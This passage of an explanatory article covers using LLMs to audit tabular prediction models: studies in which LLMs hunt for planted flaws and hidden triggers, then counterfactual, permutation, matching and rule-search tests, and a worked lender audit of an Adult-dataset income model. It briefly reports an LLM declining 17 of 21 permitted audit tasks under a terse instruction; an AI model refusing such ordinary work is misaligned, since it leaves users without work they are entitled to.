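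The 164 reports that the program could not find, 15% of everything it checked, are more worrying. Some may hold only for one unusual profile that Astra constructed, and others may be false.

Reports of wrong directions were the least reliable, with 22 passing and 91 failing. Astra found planted reversals in 21 runs, so at most one of the reports that passed was about something other than a planted flaw. An auditor who reads that a model has the direction of a risk factor wrong has good reason to check the claim before passing it on.

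Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, meaning those without a planted flaw. It listed more problems per run for clean models (17.3 on average) than for flawed ones (10.0). Some of these problems may be real, since a clean model can still have flaws that nobody planted. But the first problem on the list passed the check in just 6 of the runs, and in 11 the program could not find it in the model. Reading only the first item would have worked well on the flawed models, but an auditor doesn't know in advance which models are flawed.

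### Relationships in later patients

Astra also had to list relationships in each model that went beyond standard medical knowledge. It produced 601 from the clean models after repeated runs were merged. Liu and Yang tested whether each relationship held in the patients who joined the trial later. They fitted a logistic regression with all 25 features plus a term for the relationship, and counted the relationship as holding if the term had the predicted sign and its 95% interval excluded zero.

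They compared Astra with three sources that need no LLM. A regression scan searched the training data for the strongest candidates, a standard statistic picked out the strongest interactions in the models, and a program drew random pairs of features. They also repeated the comparison using only relationships that had first passed the same test on the training data:

| Source | Held in later patients | Held, after passing on the training data |
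|---|---|---|
| Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The second column is the fairer comparison because the scan's list was shorter and held only its best candidates. In that column, Astra and the scan did about equally well. Astra found 19 distinct relationships that held after the check, and 16 of them were also on the scan's list. The probabilities Astra attached to its relationships only weakly predicted which ones would hold.

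Astra may have read the models correctly despite the low rate. A flexible model fits a good deal of noise, and an accurate description includes that noise.

Checking whether a pattern holds in later patients is also a weak test. The asthma rule would probably have passed, because the next year's asthma patients would have gone to intensive care too. The test can reveal that a pattern exists only in the training rows, but it can't explain why a pattern exists.

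### Whether seeing inside the model helps

Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks (the numbers they learned in training) as well as the ability to query them. This raised the average R² of its surrogates only slightly, from 0.947 with queries alone to 0.951.

In a more detailed companion study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained neural networks of 105 to 38,401 weights on them. Most networks contained a planted relationship between the risk of death and one or two laboratory values, which had neutral names so that general knowledge could not reveal the relationship. Astra had either the weights printed in the prompt and no tools, a calculator that held the weights, or a calculator that returned only predictions.

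Another network's flaw came from its training labels. Liu and Yang lowered the recorded death rate of women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the patients, to imitate a place where families take dying patients home and the hospital never records the death. The network learned to underestimate these women's risk by 1.6 on the log-odds scale.

| What Astra had | Relationship found in networks with 3,457 weights | Underestimated women found |
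|---|---|---|
| Weights, no tools | 4 of 6 runs | 2 of 3 runs |
| Calculator and weights | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| Calculator and predictions only | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 3 runs |

With the calculator, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, across every network size tested, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. Without the calculator, it read networks of 353 weights reliably but struggled with larger ones. In the failed replies, it wrote that it could not carry out its planned calculations and had instead described the network's behavior around one typical patient. That description was accurate for the typical patient but not for very different patients.

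With the calculator, Astra also described the group of women almost perfectly in all six runs. It raised a false alarm in one of six runs on a comparison network without the flaw. Two other GPT models put the age limit at 70 instead of 65, and a third missed the group.

Whether Astra attempted a task also depended on the wording of the instructions. The no-tools result for the women in the table comes from a detailed instruction that told Astra to choose a sensible interpretation of anything left open and carry on. With that instruction, it declined none of 24 tasks that asked it to audit or repair a network. With only "Answer the user's request", it declined 17 of 21. One reason it gave was that a group's risk can't be called too low without first defining what it should be. An auditor who gets an empty list of problems should therefore check whether the LLM actually attempted the audit.

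An auditor can learn the same thing by querying an additive model as by looking inside it. If the auditor changes only a person's age and records how the log-odds change, the result is the age curve, apart from its vertical position, which is arbitrary. TalkToEBM saves the LLM this work but gives it no information that it couldn't get from enough queries.

Queries reveal only how a model behaves on the cases someone sends. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, studied this limit with small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request can go to automatic planning or needs an expert. A written protocol gave four rules for sending a request to the expert. In the training data for some networks, one rule applied only when another did too. This allowed a spurious reason to arise, because the network could ignore the first rule and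 still get every training case right.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the weights, with no tools and no hint about the kind of flaw. It correctly described the flaw in 16 of 18 networks, including all 12 with an ignored rule and all three with a shifted threshold. The two it missed had a hidden trigger, which produced wrong decisions only when a structure was missing and the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. With up to 150 queries instead of the weights, Claude detected the ignored rules and the shifted threshold in the networks it tried, taking two to three minutes for each. It found one of the three triggers using the weights and a different one using queries, so neither kind of access is a reliable way to find a flaw that affects a handful of unusual cases.

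Like Astra, Claude had trouble clearing healthy networks. It cleared only two of five without being forced to answer. One forced verdict was a false alarm, and the change Claude proposed would have made 2,018 correct decisions wrong.

The protocol defined every correct answer, so a program could check these networks against it. The program compared each network's decisions with the protocol on about 400,000 requests and separated all the flawed networks from the healthy ones in under a second. Few models of people can be checked this way, since no protocol defines, for example, who should earn over $50,000.

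Repairs require access to the weights. Claude fixed all 16 flaws it had identified, usually by changing three of the 433 numbers in a network. But several repairs failed when the network ran in a common lower-precision format, because they used very large weights. In most of these cases, the network then sent every request to automatic planning, including the ones that needed an expert.

### A flaw like reliance on marital status

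The flaws in the stroke study were large. Most shifted the log-odds by a full unit, enough to cut a 50% risk to 27%. The prompt also described the three kinds of problem to look for. The study tested only one LLM on one dataset, which is public and much analyzed, so Astra's training data may have included some of its results. Liu and Yang acknowledge all of this and add that a general auditor would have to show that it can find flaws that weren't described in advance. The radiotherapy study comes closer to that test, but its prompt included the correct rules.

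The one flaw that Astra missed was the smallest reversal, which suggests that small flaws are harder to find, but a single miss can't establish a threshold. The missed reversal changed the log-odds of 18% of patients by 0.58 on average, while one that Astra found in all three runs changed the log-odds of 24% by 0.63. The missed factor was a disorder of spatial vision, which also helps define one of the stroke syndromes in the data. Perhaps Astra took the wrong sign to be an effect of the overlap between the two columns. An auditor of the Adult dataset could make the same mistake with "married" and "husband".

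A very accurate surrogate can also miss a small flaw in the model. Suppose a model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, and the model lowers them by 0.3 for one person in ten. If the surrogate left this out, its R² would fall by only 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3², or about 0.008.

However, a model can rely heavily on marital status. In *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023), marital status had the largest share of total importance by Shapley values in a boosted model trained on Adult, at 22.7%, ahead of education at 17.8%. The paper calls this "difficult to explain". An LLM could still leave this reliance off a list of problems, because it fits none of the three kinds of problem in the stroke study's prompt. The direction is expected, since married people do have higher incomes in Adult. Marital status is a category, so it has no cut point where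 a step could occur. The check for subgroups measures how far a group departs from a formula that already includes each feature's own effect, so a bonus for everyone who is married would not count as a departure, whatever its size.

Astra would probably still describe the bonus, because a surrogate without it would fit badly. But the auditor would have to look for it among a hundred or more terms, with the effect split between "married", "husband" and perhaps products with age or hours worked. The bonus could appear among the problems only if the prompt included a rule that the model must not use marital status.

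*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes the closest test of this kind, which uses images. It introduced 130 object-recognition models, each built to depend on a known attribute, to test an AI agent that forms and checks hypotheses about what a model relies on. A version for tables could build in reliance on marital status at several strengths, directly in some models and through the relationship column in others, without mentioning that reliance in the prompt.

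## Running an audit and confirming its findings

An LLM can list dozens of suspicious reasons within minutes. Most of the work in an audit is finding out which of them are real. The procedure has eight steps:

1. State whether the audit concerns the dataset, the model or a causal claim.
2. List the acceptable reasons before reading any explanation.
3. Choose cases, including wrong predictions and members of small groups.
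4. Have the LLM explain each case several times.
5. Sort the reasons into categories and count them.
6. Rewrite each suspect reason as a claim that a test could contradict.
7. Test the claim on rows that played no part in finding it.
8. Decide what to do.

### From explanations to claims

Stating what is being audited keeps auditors from using evidence about one question to answer another. For example, *Causal generalized linear models via Pearson risk invariance* (2024) describes an automatic search through all 256 combinations of eight columns from the 1994 census data. The search selected age, education, marital status and occupation as the causal determinants of a high income. Even if this result were correct, it would not show that a particular lender's model uses marital status. The result may also be wrong, because no search through these columns can reveal whether the income label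 includes a spouse's pay.

The list of acceptable reasons sorts the columns into those the model may use, those it may not, and those that need an explanation. It should also state how large an effect has to be before it counts as a problem. An auditor who decides this after reading a fluent explanation can easily talk themselves into accepting the explanation. Auditors can fix mistakes in the plan until they have results. In their stroke study, Liu and Yang changed seven points of their plan after committing to it, all before the first run.

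Random sampling alone can leave too few cases from small groups. A random sample of 300 rows from Adult's training set would include only about 14 wives, so the auditor should add more of them, along with cases the model got wrong. The auditor should count these added cases separately, since only the random ones show how common a reason is.

Asking an LLM for the same explanation several times shows how stable it is. In a study of simulated patients, Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra read the same network three times without tools. Its estimates of one planted relationship ranged from zero to 2.4 times the true strength. With a calculator, its estimates stayed within 10% of the true strength. But repetition can't correct a mistake that the LLM makes every time.

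Before counting reasons, the auditor has to decide whether "married", "husband" and "has a family to support" are one reason or three. "The model gives married people a higher score" and "married men earn more" belong in separate categories, because only the first is about the model. Two people can independently sort the same fifty explanations to check whether the categories are clear.

A test could refute the claim that "changing married people's records to never married lowers their log-odds by at least 0.25 on average," but "the model favors settled family men" is too vague to refute. Liu and Yang got testable claims by making the LLM report every problem in a fixed format, with the column, the direction or cut point, and usually the size of the effect.

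### How many flags are real

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 features across many models and 5% of them are at fault. The LLM flags 96% of the faulty features, the rate at which Astra found planted flaws in the stroke study, and 30% of the sound ones. It then flags 48 of the 50 faulty features and 285 of the 950 sound ones, so only 48 of its 333 flags are correct, about 14%. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{fault} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

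where *π* is the share of features at fault, *s* the share of faulty features that the LLM flags, and *f* the share of sound features that it flags. Here *π* and *f* are assumptions, and *s* is probably optimistic because the planted flaws were large.

Finding every fault would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 15%, whereas wrongly flagging 5% of sound features instead of 30% would raise it to 50%.

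A second test can have a similar effect. If it confirms 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, about 43 correct and 29 false flags remain, so about 60% are correct. This assumes that the second test's errors are unrelated to the LLM's. Asking the same LLM whether it is sure violates that assumption, because the belief that led it to raise the flag will probably lead it to give the same answer again.

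### Tests and what they miss

The most direct test of a model is a counterfactual test, which changes a value in a person's record and runs the model again. The auditor should record the change in log-odds as well as the prediction. A change that lowers the log-odds by 1 reverses the prediction for a person at 0.5 but not for a person at 3, although it affects both people's log-odds equally. The test misses reliance on the same information in another column, and it can create impossible records, such as a never-married husband.

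Shuffling a column among the rows measures how much the model's accuracy depends on it:

$$\text{importance of } j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i^{(j)})\bigr) - L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where *L* is the error of prediction *f* for row *i*, and *x*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is that row with a value of feature *j* from a random other row. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain why this misleads when columns are correlated. If a table records sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy makes the model judge pregnant men as often as pregnant women. It never saw such cases in training, so its errors there reveal little about its normal behavior.

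In one simulation, five features had equal effects on the outcome, but when two of them were strongly correlated, random forests and neural networks gave those two more importance than the other three. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that in linear models, correlation with other features can also give a nonzero importance to a feature with no effect, however large the test set is.

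An auditor can avoid impossible records by shuffling values only among people who are alike in the other columns. But all husbands are married, so shuffling marital status among husbands changes nothing, and the column looks unimportant. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) notes, this kind of shuffling changes the meaning of the result, which now measures what a column adds to the others.

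Retraining the model without a column has a similar limitation. For a linear model with squared error, the results of Hooker and Mentch give approximately

$$\text{loss from shuffling} = 2\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j), \qquad \text{loss from retraining} = \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j \mid \text{other features})$$

where *β* is the feature's weight and the last term is the variance that the other features can't predict. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variance is left. If one column fully determines another, nothing is left, and retraining without the second column costs no accuracy, however heavily the original model relied on it. The test therefore shows whether a developer could do without a column, which is useful for choosing a remedy but is poor evidence of what the existing model uses.

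The choice of test can change the conclusion in real data too. In a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high in importance when Hooker and Mentch used ordinary shuffling but low when they retrained the model after shuffling. Other columns, such as the season, probably contain much of the same information as temperature. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling both columns of a correlated pair together and then retraining the model.

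Comparing matched groups avoids invented records. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, pair each woman in a dataset with a similar man, choosing the pairs so that the total difference is as small as possible:

$$\min_{m}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c\bigl(x_i, m(x_i)\bigr)$$

where *m*(*x*ᵢ) is the man paired with woman *i* and *c* measures how much the two differ. For large datasets, they approximate the pairing with a neural network. They then look at the pairs in which the model treats the two people differently.

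One of their examples is a hiring model that uses only hair length and work experience. It has no column for sex, so an auditor can't change a person's sex and run the model again. Matching still revealed that the rejected women whose male counterparts got the job had much less experience than those men. Someone who knows the job would have to judge whether that justifies the difference. The pairs also depend on how the auditor measures similarity, and they can't show that sex caused the difference in treatment.

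A reason that holds only in one dataset will pass all of these tests, so the auditor also needs other data, such as records from a later year or another place. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023), for example, splits ACSIncome by location to look for features that predict income consistently. The other data must define the label the same way, or a difference in results may come from the definition. A pattern that holds in every dataset can still have a non-causal explanation, or the law may forbid a model to use it.

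### Controls

A control is a run of the audit with a known answer. The simplest control uses a clean model, one without the suspected fault, to show how many problems the LLM reports anyway. The prompt should be exactly the same as the one used for the real model. In the simulated networks that Liu and Yang audited without tools, Astra raised false alarms on controls only when the prompt specified what to treat as normal.

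The auditor can test how much an LLM relies on column names by replacing the names and categories with neutral codes. If a finding then disappears, it may have come from the words rather than the data, although the LLM may also need the words to recognize a real problem. The auditor can also shuffle the columns, since their order shouldn't affect the findings. Liu and Yang ran a similar test on a network. They rearranged its units and reversed the signs of half of them, which changed every weight but no predictions, and Astra still found the same relationships at almost the same strength.

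In another control, the LLM gets the cases and predictions but can't read or query the model. The reasons it gives then come from its general beliefs and the cases. As with shuffled labels, a reason that appears almost as often in the control as in the audit is weak evidence about how the model works.

Finally, the auditor can plant a flaw to see whether the LLM finds it. The flaw has to be real and hidden, and Liu and Yang nearly got both wrong. They planned to reverse the effect of a randomly chosen risk factor, but that factor had almost no effect in the model. Their tool's error messages also exposed the layer of code that added the flaws. They corrected both problems before the first run. Their comparison script also needed work, because an early version found no planted subgroups in a trial. Finding a planted flaw is evidence only that the LLM can find flaws of a similar kind and size.

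### How many queries an audit needs

An auditor who can only query a model may have to pay for each query or stay within a query limit. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) examines which explanations reduce the number of queries needed to detect that a model relies on a feature. In the paper, a model relies on a feature if at least one pair of records that differ only in that feature get different predictions.

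Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs. If a share *ε* of all pairs get different predictions, the number of pairs needed to find one with probability 1 − *δ* is about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For a feature that matters in 1% of pairs, a 95% chance of success takes about 300 pairs.

One query is enough to show which features a linear classifier uses if the answer comes with a counterfactual explanation, which here means the closest record with a different prediction. The shortest route to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Suppose the weights are 2, 1 and 0 and a record's score is 5. The closest point on the boundary is then 2 lower on the first feature, 1 lower on the second and unchanged on the third, so the auditor can see that the model ignores the third feature. The proof assumes that every feature can take any value,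 but some features in real tables, such as marital status, can take only a few.

Yadav and colleagues also studied anchors, which describe a region where all records get the same prediction. In the worst case, anchors don't help, because the region may extend from the record only in the direction away from the decision boundary. But typical anchors more than halved the number of queries the auditor needed to learn a linear model of the Adult dataset.

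If a decision tree reveals the path behind each prediction, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes. In practice it was far smaller. These are the average numbers of queries needed to detect that trees trained on Adult used sex:

| Levels in the tree | Nodes | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| 12 | 552 | 9 | 299 |
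| 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |

These results hold only if the explanations come from the model and are true, and an LLM's explanations may not meet those conditions. An auditor can easily check that a proposed record gets a different prediction, but it can be very hard to confirm that no closer record would. When false explanations are likely, Yadav and colleagues consider random pairs better than verifying anchors. Their definition treats a feature that reverses one prediction in a million the same as one that reverses half of them, and it does not cover proxies.

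### Audits without an LLM

Software can also search for problems without an LLM. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis et al., 2015) searches a table for groups in which a protected attribute is strongly associated with an outcome. It splits people by whichever feature makes the association strongest, then splits the resulting groups again. It searches one part of the data and tests its findings on another, correcting for the number of tests.

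In the Adult dataset, FairTest found 108 groups with a possible association between income and a protected attribute. Of these, 57 passed the statistical test, and FairTest reported the 10 in which the association was stronger than in any larger group containing them. Among people with an education code of 12 or more, 54% of men and 24% of women had high incomes. Among federal employees aged 42 or under who worked at most 55 hours a week, the figures were 37% for white people and 9% for Black people, though the test data included only 68 Black people in this group.

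These findings describe the labels in Adult, not a model, so they depend on whether those labels include a spouse's income, which is disputed. An audit without an LLM also needs someone who knows what the columns mean. Tramèr and colleagues misread the education codes as years of schooling. They described one group as older people with 9 to 11 years of education, which suggests that these people left school early, but code 9 is a high-school diploma and code 11 is a vocational associate degree.

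FairTest can also check a possible explanation for a difference. In data on 1973 graduate admissions, Berkeley had admitted 48% of men and 32% of women. When FairTest compared applicants to the same department, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and the only department with a significant gap had favored women. Each follow-up needs fresh test data. In a simulation of Staples's prices, the number of groups FairTest reported fell from 21 when the developers planned for one round of tests to 15 for two rounds and 13 for three.

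To test FairTest, Tramèr and colleagues planted ten disparities in data on about a million synthetic users. The tool reliably found strong disparities that affected a few hundred people, often missed weak ones in small groups, and raised no false alarms.

An auditor can instead pose precise questions about a model. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) turns a decision tree into rules that a program can search. The user adds conditions, such as "only sex may change", and the program determines whether any record that meets them gets a different prediction. For a more complex model, the program searches a simple tree that imitates it.

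They asked how many of 1,000 predictions on Adult could be reversed by changing only protected attributes:

| What could change | Decision tree | Tree imitating XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Age | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| Sex | 12.0% | 4.8% |
| Age and sex | 17.5% | 10.1% |

Both trees had at most five levels. The second agreed with XGBoost on 94.8% of cases, so some of these reversals may not occur in XGBoost itself. The figure for sex also depended on the size of the imitation, rising from 4.8% to 6.9% with three levels instead of five.

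State and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not cover proxies. This limitation matters more because their version of Adult left out the columns for marital status and relationship. Most of the married people in Adult are men, so the models may have used sex partly as a stand-in for marriage. An auditor who correctly concluded that the models discriminated between otherwise identical men and women could easily be wrong about why.

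Both programs answer their questions more reliably than an LLM would, but someone has to choose the questions. An LLM could suggest that "husband" reveals marital status, and a program could then test how much that matters.

### An audit of an income model

Suppose a US lender is considering a vendor's model that was built from the Adult dataset and estimates whether applicants earn over $50,000. The lender can query the model but can't see inside it. The lender's figures below are invented.

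The lender is auditing the model and accepts education, occupation, hours worked and capital gains as reasons for its predictions. It bars marital status, sex, race and native country, and the relationship column needs an explanation. The lender decides in advance that a barred reason is a problem if it changes more than 20 of 1,000 predictions.

The lender selects 300 rows that the vendor did not use for training: 100 at random, 100 that the model got wrong and 100 from small groups such as wives and widowed people. An LLM that can query the model explains each prediction three times. The lender then repeats this with two controls:

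| Reason | Explanations citing it, of 900 | Without access to the model | With neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 640 | 610 | 420 |
| Marital status | 610 | 560 | 90 |
| Relationship | 70 | 60 | 450 |

Marital status appears in two thirds of the explanations, but it appears nearly as often when the LLM has no access to the model. When the columns are given neutral names, the LLM mostly cites the relationship column instead. The lender therefore tests both columns, separately and together, on new rows.

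The first test changes the records of 1,000 married people, setting their marital status to "never married", their relationship to "not in family", or both. For the last test, the vendor agrees to retrain the model.

| Test | Marital status | Relationship | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed, of 1,000 | 12 | 290 | 310 |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling | 0.2 points | 4.1 points | 4.6 points |
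| Accuracy lost by retraining without the column | 0.0 points | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

Changing both the marital status and relationship columns shows that being married matters a great deal to the model, which gets most of this information from "husband" and "wife" in the relationship column. A lender that changed only marital status would have cleared the model, because the result of 12 is below the lender's limit of 20. A lender that relied only on retraining could have dismissed both columns.

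For example, one applicant is a husband with log-odds of 1.0, or a probability of 73%. Changing only his marital status lowers his log-odds by 0.2, to 0.8, and his probability to 69%. Changing his relationship as well lowers his log-odds by another 1.9, to −1.1. His probability is then 25%, and the prediction becomes "no".

"Husband" also describes a person's position in the household, so the lender checks whether household position matters on its own. When it changes the recorded value for 1,000 unmarried people from "not in family" to "other relative", only 3 predictions change, so marriage is the more likely explanation.

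Finally, the lender tests the model on 2,000 past applicants whose payslips show their own pay, with the income threshold adjusted for inflation. The model predicts a high income for 40% of married applicants and 9% of unmarried applicants, but the true figures are 27% and 22%. One would expect these errors if Adult's label included a spouse's pay, though three decades of social change could also have contributed.

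### Remedies and the decision

The lender has several options. The vendor supplies three new versions, and the lender runs them on the same past applicants (these figures are also invented):

| Version | Married, predicted high | Unmarried, predicted high | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 9% | 78% |
| Without marital status | 40% | 9% | 78% |
| Without marital status and relationship | 33% | 13% | 80% |
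| Without either, with a label for personal income | 28% | 21% | 84% |
| True share | 27% | 22% | |

Dropping only marital status removes the barred column from the model but achieves nothing else. Dropping both columns helps, but the gap remains too wide because age and sex still partly predict marriage. The vendor could instead merge the columns into one that records only whether a person lives with relatives. The merged column would keep some household information but might still be a proxy for marital status.

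The vendor dealt with the cause of the error by correcting the label. It trained on a version of ACSIncome, whose label is each person's own income. Old and new accuracy figures on held-back rows therefore no longer measure the same thing, so the lender compares the model versions on its own applicants. The new data may also have faults that Adult did not have.

If the model were additive, the vendor could set the points for "married", "husband" and "wife" to those for unmarried people. Without retraining, the model could not learn to use other columns as substitutes. But it would then predict too few high incomes overall, because married people would lose points and nobody would gain any. The vendor would have to adjust the model's constant and test it again.

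The lender could also restrict how it uses the model. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this for a model of hospital visits that made larger errors for older patients. An insurer could adjust premiums only for patients whose predictions had high confidence, about half of the total. The rest would need another procedure, and if most of them were older, the restriction would also treat age groups differently.

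Sometimes the right choice is to keep a feature and justify it in writing. A historian who used the original model to fill in missing values in 1994 census records could reasonably keep marital status, since it predicts the label as the survey recorded it. The lender can't, because Regulation B forbids giving applicants points for being married.

The lender therefore rejects the original model and chooses the version with the corrected label and neither column. It asks the vendor to remove sex, race and native country, then repeats the tests on the new model. Married applicants are still 7 percentage points more likely than unmarried applicants to get a "yes". When the lender compares married and unmarried applicants with similar education, occupations and hours, the difference falls to 1 point. It accepts the model on that basis, records the remaining difference and the reasons for accepting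 it, and schedules another check on next year's applicants.
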